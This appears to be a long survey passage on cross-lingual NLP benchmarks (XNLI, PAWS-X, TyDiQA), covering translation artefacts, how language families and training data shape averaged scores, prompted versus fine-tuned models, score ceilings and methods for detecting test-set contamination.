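| Model | Translated test set | Native-written test set |
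|---|---|---|
| XLM-R large | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| IXAmBERT | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| mBERT | 14.7 | 10.4 |

On average, the gains are about two points smaller on native text, which the researchers attribute to the mismatch between translated training data and original test data. But XLM-R's gain hardly changed, and mBERT still gained ten points on native text. mBERT's pretraining data included little Basque, so training in the language must have helped. The native test set has only 621 pairs, which gives each score a margin of error of more than three points, so the differences between the two columns are uncertain.

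The quality of the machine translation also affects these comparisons. In 2023, Artetxe and colleagues replaced the official XNLI translations with NLLB's. Translate-test rose from 76.8% to 79.9%, while translate-train rose only from 83.3% to 83.5%. Translate-train reached 84.3% when the translations were generated by sampling words instead of searching for the most probable sentence. Earlier papers therefore found translate-test much weaker than the alternatives partly because they used an older translation system.

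An average across languages can hide poor translations into one of them. Heredia and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller XLM-R separately on 14 machine translations of MultiNLI, each into a different language, and tested each model on translated Basque. The model trained on Urdu scored 66.5%, while the other 13 scored between 71.8% and 73.9%. Poor Urdu translations may well be the cause, because the model trained on Swahili scored 71.8% even though XLM-R's pretraining text had less Swahili than Urdu (1.6 gigabytes against 5.7). Such translations would inflate the ratio that Turc and colleagues proposed.

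The same experiment may also help explain why Turc and colleagues found that machine-translated German and Russian were better source languages than English. Original English was the best of the 15 training languages on the native Basque pairs, with 65.3%, but came 13th on uncorrected machine translations into Basque. A translated source language may have an advantage on XNLI simply because the test items are also translations.

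### Text that resembles English

Clark and colleagues avoided translation for nearly the opposite reason. They argue that translated text is too easy for a model trained in English. Translators tend to keep English word order where the other language allows several orders, and they often write more formally than usual. Translated datasets also keep the topics of the English originals. One of TyDiQA's Bengali questions is about the taste of sapodilla, a fruit that is unlikely to come up in an English dataset.

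The two arguments are compatible, because they concern different effects. Lin, Liu and Li (2026), in *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, express the total effect as a sum:

score on translated text − score on natural text = TT + E

Here "natural text" means the items as a native speaker would have written them. TT is the gain from traces of English, and E is the change, usually a loss, from distorted meaning. The loss of overlap described above would be a third term, also negative on XNLI. All three can affect the same benchmark and partly cancel out. Nobody can observe their sum directly, because the natural version of each item doesn't exist.

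Lin and colleagues tried to estimate the terms for large language models, using Chinese translations of English exam questions. They first translated the questions back into English. Three OpenAI models scored 2.2 points higher on the original English than on these versions, but the interval ran from 0.1 to 4.4 points and included zero when they excluded a model whose answers were often unreadable. They also had a language model rewrite the Chinese to sound more natural without changing the content. With the unreliable model still excluded, scores rose about ten points on questions with strong traces of English but did not rise on those with few traces. In this case English-like Chinese seems to have made the questions harder, the opposite of what Clark and colleagues feared.

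The evidence that translation changes scores is clearer for topics than for style. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) ranked 29 language models on translated exam questions and on tests written in Nordic and Baltic languages. The rankings agreed closely when the native test covered school and university subjects (a rank correlation of up to 0.89), but much less when it covered facts about Sweden (0.51). The Swedish test also required free-form answers instead of multiple choice, which may account for some of the difference. The content of XNLI and PAWS-X comes from English, so they can't reveal gaps in local knowledge.

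Agrawal and colleagues replaced the professional translations in the XNLI test set with Google's translations of the same English items. Their experiment probably involves effects in both directions. The table gives XLM-R's accuracy, with its transfer gap in brackets.

| Text used for fine-tuning | English | Professional translations | Google translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | 89.3 | 79.9 (9.4) | 83.6 (5.7) |
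| English, translated via Spanish | 89.2 | 81.7 (7.5) | 84.7 (4.5) |

With both changes, the gap falls by more than half. Some of this drop is a real correction, since the English labels fitted Google's Hindi and Urdu translations better. But machine translations may also be easier for a model trained in English, because they tend to be more literal and may repeat the same word where two human translators would differ. The true gap for well-translated, natural text could be between 4.5 and 9.4 points, or outside that range.

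### Mistranslated and native-written items

The switch to Google's translations raised accuracy by 7.8 points in Urdu and 4.6 in Swahili, but only 1.1 in Spanish. This fits with the mistranslations found in low-resource languages. In one Hindi item, the English premise is "I'll call you back in about an hour, he says" and the hypothesis is "He said they were done speaking." The Hindi hypothesis means they were speaking, so the two sentences no longer conflict, but the label is still "contradiction".

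Heredia and colleagues machine-translated XNLI into Basque and then hired professionals to edit the result. XLM-R's zero-shot accuracy rose from 75.4% on the raw translations to 81.1% on the edited ones. Machine translation had turned "No, I live off campus" into "I don't live off campus" and "I like feeling myself" into "I like the vessel myself". Such errors most often turned an entailment or a contradiction into a neutral pair. Translation quality therefore depends on the language, the system and the translators, and the Urdu results don't show that machine translations are generally better than professional ones.

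The loss in Basque is similar to an estimate for large language models. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that accuracy was about six to eight points lower on items with translation errors, after controlling for the models' performance on the English originals.

Correct translations can still be unnatural. Hu, Richardson and colleagues (2020), in *OCNLI*, give an example from XNLI's Chinese development set in which a long sentence about American writers keeps their names in English and uses a kind of relative clause that Chinese writers avoid. They instead had university students write about 56,000 inference pairs in Chinese. The best model they tested scored about 78% on these pairs, compared with about 90% for people.

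Scores on native-written sets are often lower than on XNLI, but translation is only one of the possible reasons. XLM-R's zero-shot accuracy fell from 81.1% on the edited Basque translations to 73.8% on the native pairs. The writers of the native pairs were told to avoid the usual cues, and many pairs refer to Basque culture. Heredia and colleagues also prompted three generative models without fine-tuning them on MultiNLI. These models scored about the same on both sets (50.9% and 53.3% for the best one). This suggests that the encoders lost accuracy because the native pairs lacked the cues they had learned from MultiNLI, although the generative models' scores were also lower to begin with and had less room to fall.

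The Spanish set is better evidence about translation itself because researchers can compare original and translated versions of the same items. Artetxe and colleagues recommend that future benchmarks either use original text in every language, as TyDiQA does, or start from a language other than English and translate into English as well. If researchers translate from English, they should let translators see the whole document.

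### What is known about PAWS-X

PAWS-X's translators also translated each sentence separately, which led to inconsistent names. The effect on scores is less clear than for XNLI. In an appendix, Agrawal and colleagues replaced the test set's professional translations with NLLB's and tested XLM-R fine-tuned on English.

| Test items | German | Spanish | French | Chinese | Japanese | Korean | Mean |
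|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional translations | 90.9 | 90.4 | 91.6 | 84.2 | 80.5 | 80.8 | 86.4 |
| NLLB translations | 92.3 | 92.3 | 91.2 | 88.6 | 83.4 | 85.7 | 88.9 |

The English score was 95.9%, so the gap fell from 9.5 to 7.0 points. The researchers take the gains in Korean and Chinese as a sign of inconsistent human translations. But literal machine translations that keep the English word order may also make the task easier.

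Results on PAWS-X also point to an effect of translation. In the 2023 experiments by Artetxe and colleagues, training RoBERTa on English sentences translated into another language and back raised its translate-test accuracy from 87.3% to 89.9%. Some of that gain may come from making the training data more like the machine-translated test data, since the same training also helped on Amazon reviews, which had been translated only for testing. Having NLLB translate the two sentences of a pair together added only 0.9 points, compared with 3.0 on XNLI, which suggests that lost overlap between the sentences does less harm on PAWS-X.

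The accuracies by label that Rajaee and Monz report for PAWS-X imply that XLM-R answered "paraphrase" for about 44% of same-language pairs and mBERT for about 46%, close to the true share of 45.4%. These figures don't show the bias one would expect by analogy with XNLI, which is that models answer "not a paraphrase" too often outside English because they have rarely seen a paraphrase with few shared words. The figures include English, but it is only one of seven languages and could not hide a bias as large as the one on XNLI.

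The difference may be partly because many of the English PAWS paraphrases are back-translations, so a model fine-tuned on PAWS has already been trained on machine-translated text when it is tested on translated items. No experiment discussed here tests this explanation. None uses PAWS-style pairs written in another language and then translated into English, so the calculation that separated the effect of translation from the effect of language in Spanish inference can't be repeated for paraphrases.

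## How language family, script and training data affect averages and gains

Papers usually summarise a benchmark with its average score across languages. The three benchmarks cover very different sets of languages, and only English appears in all three. The table sorts the other languages by family and script. Each language in the "other families" row belongs to a different family.

| | XNLI | PAWS-X | TyDiQA gold passage |
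|---|---|---|---|
| Indo-European | French, Spanish, German, Greek, Bulgarian, Russian, Hindi, Urdu | French, Spanish, German | Russian, Bengali |
| Other families | Arabic, Chinese, Swahili, Thai, Turkish, Vietnamese | Chinese, Japanese, Korean | Arabic, Finnish, Indonesian, Korean, Swahili, Telugu |
| Latin script | French, Spanish, German, Swahili, Turkish, Vietnamese | French, Spanish, German | Finnish, Indonesian, Swahili |
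| Other scripts | Arabic, Bulgarian, Chinese, Greek, Hindi, Russian, Thai, Urdu | Chinese, Japanese, Korean | Arabic, Bengali, Korean, Russian, Telugu |

Indo-European languages, the family English belongs to, make up 57% of the non-English languages averaged in XNLI, half of those in PAWS-X and a quarter of those in TyDiQA.

### One model, several averages

On PAWS-X, mBERT's zero-shot mean was 78.6%, but the model averaged 84.5% on French, Spanish and German and 72.7% on Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Yang and colleagues offer two explanations: their translation system worked better for the European languages, and the Asian languages differ more from English in type and syntax. The first can't explain the zero-shot scores, because that method involves no machine translation, but it may explain part of the gap under translate-train and translate-test. To illustrate the second, they point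 out that German "Slowake" is much closer to English "Slovak" than Chinese "斯洛伐克" is. That example concerns spelling, not syntax, so the second explanation combines two factors.

The choice of languages also matters on XNLI. The table uses the XLM-R scores that Artetxe and colleagues listed in 2020, which include 88.8% for English.

| Languages in the average | Mean accuracy | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|
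| All 14 | 79.4 | 9.4 |
| French, Spanish, German, Chinese (also in PAWS-X) | 82.7 | 6.1 |
| Arabic, Russian, Swahili (also in TyDiQA) | 77.0 | 11.8 |

The model and the task are the same in every row, but the averages differ by up to 5.7 points, more than the 4.7 points between the base and large versions of XLM-R in Conneau and colleagues' results. A model's transfer gaps on PAWS-X and XNLI are therefore weak evidence of which task transfers better unless both are computed over the same languages.

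Family alone is a poor guide to the scores. XLM-R's best and worst XNLI languages outside English, Spanish and Urdu, are both Indo-European.

### Factors that vary together

Languages related to English also tend to share its script, many of its words and much of its word order, and to have more text online. In PAWS-X these advantages coincide almost perfectly. The table gives mBERT's zero-shot accuracy for each language and, because mBERT was trained on Wikipedia, the number of Wikipedia articles that Hu and colleagues list for it.

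| Language | Indo-European | Script | Usual place of the verb | Articles (millions) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Yes | Latin | Second or last | 2.37 | 82.2 |
| French | Yes | Latin | Middle | 2.16 | 85.2 |
| Spanish | Yes | Latin | Middle | 1.56 | 86.0 |
| Japanese | No | Japanese | Last | 1.18 | 70.5 |
| Chinese | No | Chinese | Middle | 1.09 | 75.8 |
| Korean | No | Korean | Last | 0.47 | 71.7 |

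Hu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between mBERT's PAWS-X scores and the size of each language's Wikipedia. Among the PAWS-X languages, relatedness to English or a shared script could produce the same correlation.

XLM-R's PAWS-X scores allow a partial check of whether the amount of pretraining text explains the split between languages. The model scored about 79% in Korean and Japanese and 90% in French, Spanish and German, but its pretraining data had similar amounts of text in all five (54 gigabytes of Korean, 69 of Japanese, 57 of French, 53 of Spanish and 67 of German). The amount of text therefore can't be the main reason for the split. It looks more important on XNLI, where the two lowest-scoring languages, Swahili and Urdu, also have the least text (1.6 and 5.7 gigabytes). But Vietnamese has more than twice as much text as French and scores four points lower.

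Researchers can separate some of these factors by training models that differ in only one of them. Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) did this for shared vocabulary in *False Friends Are Not Foes*. They trained 24 small generative models, each on English and one other language, and fine-tuned them on English inference data. A word piece that occurs in both languages, such as "Batman", normally has a single vector. In some of the models, they gave such pieces a separate vector for each language, with the same text and tokenisation. In others, the two languages shared vectors only for the half of these pieces whose meanings were most similar, or only for the other half. The table gives XNLI accuracy in the second language.

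| Second language | All shared | Similar meanings shared | Different meanings shared | None shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 74.6 | 74.0 | 74.6 | 42.7 |
| German | 69.4 | 70.0 | 69.3 | 35.0 |
| Chinese | 63.3 | 60.4 | 55.9 | 36.4 |
| Arabic | 61.3 | 61.1 | 49.4 | 32.9 |
| Turkish | 49.5 | 56.1 | 52.3 | 37.8 |
| Swahili | 48.2 | 49.3 | 43.5 | 33.8 |

Without shared pieces, transfer accuracy in most languages fell close to the 33.3% expected from guessing, while English accuracy hardly changed. For Arabic and Chinese, pieces with similar meanings helped much more than the rest. Many of these are English words that occur in Arabic or Chinese text. Turkish and Swahili use the Latin script but did not show better transfer than Chinese and Arabic, so a shared script is not enough for good transfer.

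The result may not hold for large encoders. Kallini and colleagues note that shared vocabulary had only small effects in earlier experiments with bilingual encoders. Their own models had 85 million parameters outside the word vectors, and a larger or longer-trained model might connect two languages in other ways.

Tokenisation is a separate factor. A tokeniser has a limited vocabulary, and if few of its entries suit Arabic, it has to break Arabic words into many short pieces. von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026), in *Alignment without Transfer*, trained 39 generative models with a billion parameters each, on one language or on English plus German, French, Arabic or Chinese. They compared four kinds of tokeniser, all with 64,000 entries, built for 419, 20, five or two languages. Their measure of transfer was

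transfer = (L_mono − L_bi) / L_mono

For Arabic, for example, L_mono is the error that a model trained only on Arabic makes when predicting Arabic text. L_bi is the error of a model trained on the same amount of Arabic and an equal amount of English. A positive value means the English text helped.

Tokenisers built for fewer languages generally improved alignment in the early and middle layers. In the German–English model, at least 90% of sentences were closest to their translation from layer 11 onwards with the five-language tokeniser, and from layer 13 with the 419-language one. Transfer from English hardly changed, averaging between −0.2% and −0.7% over the four language pairs with every kind of tokeniser. With each one, English helped French, made little difference to German and harmed Arabic and Chinese.

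This is evidence that tokenisation alone doesn't explain the disadvantage of other scripts. But it doesn't isolate the effect of script, because German and French share a language family with English as well as a script, while Arabic and Chinese share neither. Tokenisers could still affect benchmark scores, since a better one might help the monolingual and the bilingual model equally, which would raise scores but leave this measure unchanged. Conneau and colleagues found that enlarging the vocabulary from 32,000 to 256,000 pieces, with the total number of parameters held constant, raised average XNLI accuracy by 2.8 points.

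Separating the effects of script and family requires more languages. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) estimated transfer between 38 languages from how much training a bilingual model needs to match a monolingual one. A score of zero means the bilingual model needs the same amount of target-language text, so the other language neither helps nor harms. Pairs with a shared script averaged −0.23 and pairs with different scripts −0.39. Pairs from the same family also did better, and the researchers conclude that script and family each contribute. They measured only 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest from other training results.

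Both studies measure how well a model predicts text, not how well it does a task after fine-tuning. On tasks, which factors matter most seems to vary. *Multilinguality Does not Make Sense* (2025) found that zero-shot accuracy on tasks about word meanings correlated strongly with the amount of pretraining text and less consistently with similarity in syntax. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) reviews earlier work and names syntactic similarity, particularly word order, as a key factor in several studies. Blaschke, Fedzechkina and ter Hoeve (2025), in *Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Similarity on Cross-Lingual Transfer*, compared 263 languages on tagging, parsing and topic classification and found that the effect of similarity depended on the task and on how similarity was defined. A ranking of factors from one task may therefore not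 apply to XNLI, PAWS-X or TyDiQA.

### Where an average gain comes from

When a new model raises an average, the improvement may be concentrated in a few languages. The table uses Hu and colleagues' scores to break down one of the best-known gains, that of XLM-R over mBERT. It gives XLM-R's mean advantage in points, with the number of languages in brackets.

| Benchmark | French, Spanish, German | Other Indo-European | Other families | All except English |
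|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI (accuracy) | 10.5 (3) | 14.6 (5) | 15.9 (6) | 14.3 (14) |
| PAWS-X (accuracy) | 3.4 (3) | – | 6.8 (3) | 5.1 (6) |
| TyDiQA (F1) | – | 10.9 (2) | 5.2 (6) | 6.6 (8) |

On XNLI, Thai, Swahili and Turkish account for 31% of XLM-R's total gain over mBERT across 14 languages. They also account for half of AMBER's gain from alignment training. On TyDiQA, XLM-R's mean gain over mBERT is 6.6 points, but it rises to 11.4 without Korean. XLM-R's Korean score in this run was 26.9 points below mBERT's, possibly because of a processing error.

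Better alignment would produce larger gains in languages unlike English, but XLM-R also has more parameters than mBERT and learned from far more text. Conneau and colleagues tested the effect of the training text by training models of the same design on either Wikipedia or a larger collection of web text. Some models covered seven languages and others only one. The table gives the gain in XNLI accuracy from using web text instead of Wikipedia.

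| Models | French | German | Russian | Chinese | Swahili | Urdu | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One language each | 2.6 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 10.7 | 7.8 | 4.5 |
| Seven languages, zero-shot | 1.8 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 10.4 | 4.6 | 4.5 |

A model trained only on Swahili has no second language to align with, yet it gained as much in Swahili as the multilingual model did. More text can therefore produce the whole pattern without any change in alignment. The equal means may be partly a coincidence, because the gains in German and Urdu differ considerably between the rows. Alignment may also have improved in the multilingual model. Swahili contributes 38% of the multilingual model's gain outside English, and without it the mean gain would be 3.4 points.

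Training on translated data also helps distant languages most. On PAWS-X, merged training (on the English data and its machine translations into six languages together) raised mBERT's average by 5.8 points in the three European languages and by 11.5 in the three Asian ones. The model was trained on the task in every test language, so it didn't need better alignment to improve. It also had more errors to correct in the Asian languages, and the proportion it eliminated was similar in both groups, at 37% for the European languages and 42% for the Asian ones.

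Training on Finnish data from Artetxe and colleagues raised XLM-R's XNLI accuracy by an average of 1.7 points in French, Spanish and German and 2.8 points in the other 11 languages. They think the data helped because it was translated text, like the test items. A larger gain in Urdu than in French is therefore not enough to show that a method improved alignment. To support that claim, researchers need to measure alignment separately and compare their model with one that had the same amount of extra text and training.

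### Source languages other than English

An average also depends on the language of the fine-tuning data. Turc and colleagues fine-tuned mBERT and the base version of mT5 separately on each of XNLI's 15 languages and each of PAWS-X's seven. They measured relative zero-shot ability, which is the zero-shot score as a share of the score after training in the target language. The table shows how many percentage points each source language was ahead of or behind English on this measure, averaged over all the target languages.

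| Source language | XNLI, mBERT | XNLI, mT5 | PAWS-X, mBERT | PAWS-X, mT5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | +2.0 | +2.2 | +1.3 | +1.0 |
| Russian | +1.6 | +2.5 | – | – |
| Chinese | −0.1 | +2.8 | +0.5 | +1.8 |
| Urdu | −11.4 | −0.7 | – | – |

German was consistently a better source language than English, and Russian helped even languages unlike it, such as Thai. For some source languages, the average depends strongly on which target languages are included. With mBERT on PAWS-X, fine-tuning on Chinese instead of English raised scores by 5.9 points for Japanese and 5.0 for Korean but lowered them by about three points each for German, Spanish and French. In a benchmark with more European languages, Chinese would have been a worse source than English.

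Turc and colleagues warn that differences in translation quality could distort the ranking. All the training sets except the English one were machine translations, so a language might appear to transfer well only because its translation system is good. To check this, they trained models on the XNLI test set, using both its professional translation and a new machine translation, and evaluated them on the development set. Training on German gave scores higher than training on English by 1.2 points with the professional translation and 0.6 with the machine translation. Russian was ahead of English by 0.6 and 0.7 points respectively, and Swahili was behind by 8.9 and 10.7.

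The check makes it unlikely that machine translation alone explains the advantage. But the professional versions are also translations, so German and Russian may still have gained from matching the translated evaluation items.

On the question-answering benchmark XQuAD, machine-translated Russian training data raised mBERT's average F1 by 2.8 points over English in the languages other than English, German and Russian, but lowered mT5's by 4.2. For TyDiQA, Turc and colleagues machine-translated the 14,000 original Arabic training questions into English, German and Russian, so that every version had the same content. They tested mT5 on six other languages: Bengali, Finnish, Indonesian, Korean, Swahili and Telugu. Compared with training on the English version, mT5 scored 3.7 points lower when trained on the German and 10.7 lower on the Russian, but 9.6 higher on the original Arabic. Arabic may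 be a good source language, but the Arabic data was also the only version not degraded by machine translation.

English's lead over German shrank to 0.4 points, and Russian moved 0.8 points ahead of English, when the researchers used an mT5 model pretrained on equal amounts of each language. This suggests that English's lead came partly from its large share of mT5's usual pretraining data. This model was also trained on much less text (32 billion word pieces instead of a trillion), which could be another reason for the change.

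Transfer can depend on its direction as well as on the pair of languages. In the experiments by von Rad and colleagues, adding English to training had little average effect on the other languages, but adding another language to English training made English predictions about 2.6% worse. Tripodi and Liu (2025), in *Predicate-Argument Structure Divergences in Chinese and English Parallel Sentences*, also found asymmetric transfer when they copied labels for who did what between Chinese and English sentences. A low score for transfer from English to Chinese therefore doesn't show how well a model would transfer from Chinese to English.

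### A fairer way to report results

Per-language scores should come first, since readers can calculate any other average from them. For claims about languages in general, a second average should give each family equal weight:

family-balanced mean = (sum of the mean scores of the families) / (number of families)

XLM-R averages 80.4% on XNLI across the eight Indo-European languages other than English. Averaging by family, so that these eight together count once and each of the other six languages counts once, lowers its non-English mean from 79.4% to 78.4%. The same change lowers mBERT's zero-shot mean on PAWS-X from 78.6% to 75.6%. It hardly affects the mean on TyDiQA, where Russian and Bengali are the only non-English languages that share a family.

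The balanced mean treats Spanish and Urdu as one group, despite their different scripts and very different amounts of pretraining text. It also doubles the weight of Swahili in the XNLI average, so translation errors or unstable scores on the Swahili test affect the result more. It should therefore be reported alongside the ordinary average.

Papers also need to use several fine-tuning runs and report the spread for each language, because an average can look stable while scores for single languages change. In the later version of the XLM-R paper, which averages five runs, French is 0.5 points higher than in the 2020 figures, but Swahili is 1.9 points higher and Urdu 2.1. A paper that claims a gain in low-resource languages from one run could be reporting a similar difference. If one language changes the conclusion, as Korean does for XLM-R on TyDiQA, the paper should give the average with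 and without it.

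## Prompted models, score ceilings and test data seen in training

Most of the scores so far come from mBERT and XLM-R, which are about seven years old. Newer encoders score only slightly higher. For *mmBERT* (2025), Marone, Weller and colleagues trained an encoder on text in more than 1,800 languages and compared it with XLM-R on the XTREME tasks, searching for good fine-tuning settings for each model. They also tested EuroBERT, but only on the 15 languages it was built for. *MrBERT* (2026) introduces another encoder and compares it with the same models.

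| Model | Tested by | Protocol | XNLI | PAWS-X | TyDiQA F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R base | Marone and colleagues | Fine-tuned, XTREME | 74.6 | 85.9 | 70.5 |
| mmBERT base | Marone and colleagues | Fine-tuned, XTREME | 77.1 | 87.7 | 74.5 |
| XLM-R base | *MrBERT* | XTREME tasks | 78.3 | 89.5 | 56.4 |
| mmBERT base | *MrBERT* | XTREME tasks | 80.5 | 92.3 | 64.0 |
| MrBERT | *MrBERT* | XTREME tasks | 81.3 | 91.3 | 56.3 |
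| EuroBERT 210m | Marone and colleagues | Fine-tuned, EuroBERT's languages only | 71.9 | 86.7 | – |
| mmBERT base | Marone and colleagues | Fine-tuned, EuroBERT's languages only | 77.7 | 89.0 | – |

Only scores from the same paper and protocol are comparable. For mmBERT, one of the two papers reports a score 3.4 points higher than the other's on XNLI but more than ten points lower on TyDiQA. The groups probably used different training data, languages or scoring. Results can agree closely when the settings match. For example, *ModernELECTRA* reports XNLI scores for the small version of mmBERT within half a point of the original ones in English, Arabic and German.

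EuroBERT scores nearly as well as mmBERT on XNLI in English (84.7 against 85.9), but its transfer gap over the other nine languages is 14.2 points, compared with 9.1 for mmBERT.

Encoders also remain strong for their size. Marone and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M, a small generative model from Google, in the same way. It scored 69.0% on XNLI, while the small mmBERT scored 73.6% with about half as many parameters.

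### What prompting changes

Researchers usually test large language models on these benchmarks without fine-tuning. They write a prompt containing an instruction, the test item and often a few solved examples, and the model generates its answer as text. *MEGA* (Ahuja, Diddee and colleagues, 2023) compared prompted models with fine-tuned ones on all three benchmarks. Its models are old, but few later studies cover all three benchmarks. The GPT-4 prompts contained eight solved examples in the test language, or four for TyDiQA.

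| Model | Method | XNLI | PAWS-X | TyDiQA F1 | TyDiQA exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R large | Fine-tuned on English | 79.2 | 86.4 | 65.1 | 45.0 |
| TULRv6-XXL | Fine-tuned on English | 88.8 | 93.2 | 84.6 | 73.8 |
| GPT-4 | Prompted | 75.4 | 73.0 | 71.5 | 50.9 |
| BLOOMZ | Prompted, but trained on PAWS-X and TyDiQA | 54.2 | 82.2 | 75.2 | 63.2 |

GPT-4 scored below XLM-R on PAWS-X, although it was a far more capable model. One possible reason is that fine-tuning on 49,401 pairs teaches a model what the PAWS annotators counted as a paraphrase, and eight examples in a prompt can hardly do that. A prompted model may therefore score low because it applies a different definition of paraphrase than the annotators did.

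BLOOMZ, an open model with 176 billion parameters, beat GPT-4 on PAWS-X and TyDiQA but was 21 points behind on XNLI. Its developers had included PAWS-X and TyDiQA, but not XNLI, in its instruction training (further training on many tasks written as instructions). According to *MEGA*, this training probably included the TyDiQA test questions too. This suggests that training on a task can matter more than a model's general ability, though the comparison isn't a controlled experiment.

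Prompting therefore changes what the score measures. A good zero-shot score in Swahili means that something an encoder learned from English examples also works in Swahili. A prompted model has no fixed source language. It may have learned inference from Swahili exercises, from instruction data in 50 languages, or from the Swahili examples in the prompt. The difference between its English and Swahili scores shows how unevenly it performs, but can't show how much of its Swahili performance is due to transfer from another language.

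Even for new encoders, the source language may be less fixed than it seems. mmBERT's pretraining data included about 19 billion word pieces from Flan, a collection of labelled datasets rewritten as instructions, so the model may have been trained on labelled inference or paraphrase pairs before fine-tuning.

More recent prompted scores are scarce. In *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Flash reached 73% on XNLI in its best languages, English and Spanish, and 67% in Bulgarian. Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model, scored about 24 points lower on average and got only 41% in Spanish, its second-worst language. Both are now well behind the best models.

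Developers of newer models rarely publish scores on these benchmarks. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026. About a third reported no multilingual test, and the most common multilingual tests (INCLUDE, FLORES-200 and MGSM) appeared in only four releases each.

### Prompt language and answer format

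A prompted model's score depends on the language of each part of the prompt. On XNLI in Urdu, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 49.1% with Urdu examples and 54% when a translation system translated the test items into English first, according to *MEGA*. It scored 76.2% on the English items. On another test, the same model sometimes refused to answer items in Quechua or Haitian Creole when given English examples, replying "I'm sorry, but the premise is not in a language that I understand." Examples in the test language almost entirely prevented these refusals, so the low scores were partly due to refusals rather than wrong answers.

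The instruction in a prompt is usually in English. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026), for example, defines the three XNLI labels in English and then gives a premise in the target language. Such a prompt mixes two languages even if the premise and hypothesis are in the same language. *Beyond English* (2025) compares ways of translating parts of the prompt. One Gemini model's accuracy on Arabic XNLI items ranged from 61% to 72% across four versions of the prompt.

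Unlike a fine-tuned classifier, which must choose one of the labels, a prompted model can write anything. In *MEGAVERSE* (Ahuja, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2023), the Llama 2 models scored zero in every language on IndicXNLI, a translation of XNLI into 11 Indian languages. Guessing would give about 33%, so the models probably failed to produce a recognisable label. In *Evaluating Multilingual and Code-Switched Alignment in LLMs via Synthetic Natural Language Inference* (2025), Gemma 7B scored only 17.0% in English, while another model of similar size reached 65.1%. Gemma's score is also far below chance, so it may reflect the format or a preference for one label more than understanding.

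Free-form answers cause more trouble on TyDiQA. Suppose the question is when a bridge opened, the reference answer is "1932", and the model writes "The bridge opened in 1932." The scoring rules ignore "the", which leaves four words, one of them in the reference. Precision is 0.25, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.4, while exact match is 0. An encoder that marked "1932" in the paragraph would score 1 on both F1 and exact match. A correct answer in the wrong language could score 0 on both.

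This may explain part of the difference between GPT-4 and BLOOMZ. GPT-4 was behind by 3.7 points in F1 but 12.3 in exact match. BLOOMZ had trained on TyDiQA's short answers and had probably learned how long they usually are. Researchers could have another language model judge the answers instead, but Uppadhyay and colleagues cite earlier findings that such judges often disagree with people, particularly in low-resource languages.

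### How much room is left

By April 2021, the best average score on XTREME had risen from 55.8 to 81.4, and Ruder and colleagues responded with XTREME-R. They dropped PAWS-X because recent models had left less room for improvement and because it covers only a few, not very diverse languages. They kept XNLI and TyDiQA, which they still considered challenging.

No model can reliably reach 100%, because some labels are wrong or disputed. Earlier checks of the data give a rough estimate of the highest score a careful reader could expect. The table compares this estimate with the scores of TULRv6-XXL, the best fine-tuned model in *MEGA*.

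| Benchmark | TULRv6-XXL | Rough ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| XNLI (accuracy) | 88.8 | 95, lower in some languages |
| PAWS-X (accuracy) | 93.2 | 95 to 98 |
| TyDiQA (F1) | 84.6 | 90 |

At least three of five annotators agreed on the label for 93% of XNLI's English pairs. A reader who matched all those labels and guessed on the other 7% would score about 95%.

For PAWS-X, individual raters agreed with the majority on 94.7% of the swapped Wikipedia pairs. The upper figure assumes that labels are wrong only among the 1.6% of items that mBERT got wrong in every language.

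The TyDiQA figure is the average of the human estimates for the nine languages.

A model can score above these ceilings by learning the annotators' habits and matching labels that a careful reader would reject. This seems to happen on XNLI in Urdu, where XLM-R matched the copied labels more often than native speakers did. A new model that reads Urdu better and relies less on shortcuts could score lower there.

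On PAWS-X, most of the remaining room for improvement is in the Asian languages. The mmBERT model fine-tuned by Marone and colleagues scored 95.8% in English, already within the estimated range, but 83.6% in Chinese and 81.8% in Japanese. Some of that difference may come from inconsistent human translations.

### How researchers look for contamination

The test items of all three benchmarks have been online for years, so they may be in the training data of newer models. Developers rarely publish that data, so outsiders have to infer contamination from a model's behaviour.

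One method uses the order of the test items. If a model has never seen a test set, it should find the published order no more probable than a random one. If it has seen the file, it may have learned which item follows which. The test therefore compares

log P(items in the published order) with log P(the same items, shuffled)

where P is the probability that the model gives to the whole text. Ahuja, Gumma and Sitaram (2024), in *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks*, applied this test to seven open models, using 5,000 items per benchmark and 768 random orders. They counted a benchmark as contaminated if the p-value was below 1/(1 + 768), or about 0.0013. The test flagged XNLI in all seven models and PAWS-X in six. They did not test TyDiQA.

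The result doesn't show how much of the test set a model saw or how much its score rose. The test can also miss contamination. In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained six models on the test sets of English benchmarks. When they ran the same kind of test with a looser threshold of 0.05, it detected contamination in only two of them.

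Another method is a quiz in which the model has to pick the original test item from among slightly reworded versions. In *MEGAVERSE*, Ahuja, Aggarwal and colleagues gave this quiz to GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, with 100 items per language. They concluded that XNLI, PAWS-X and TyDiQA were all highly contaminated, more so for GPT-4. But each model wrote its own reworded versions, and clumsy ones would have made the original easy to spot. The original was also always the fourth option, though the researchers corrected for a preference for that position.

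Other evidence on TyDiQA is weaker still. In *MEGA*, GPT-4 correctly filled in a form describing the languages and format of each of the three benchmarks. It could have learned this from papers about the benchmarks without seeing any test items.

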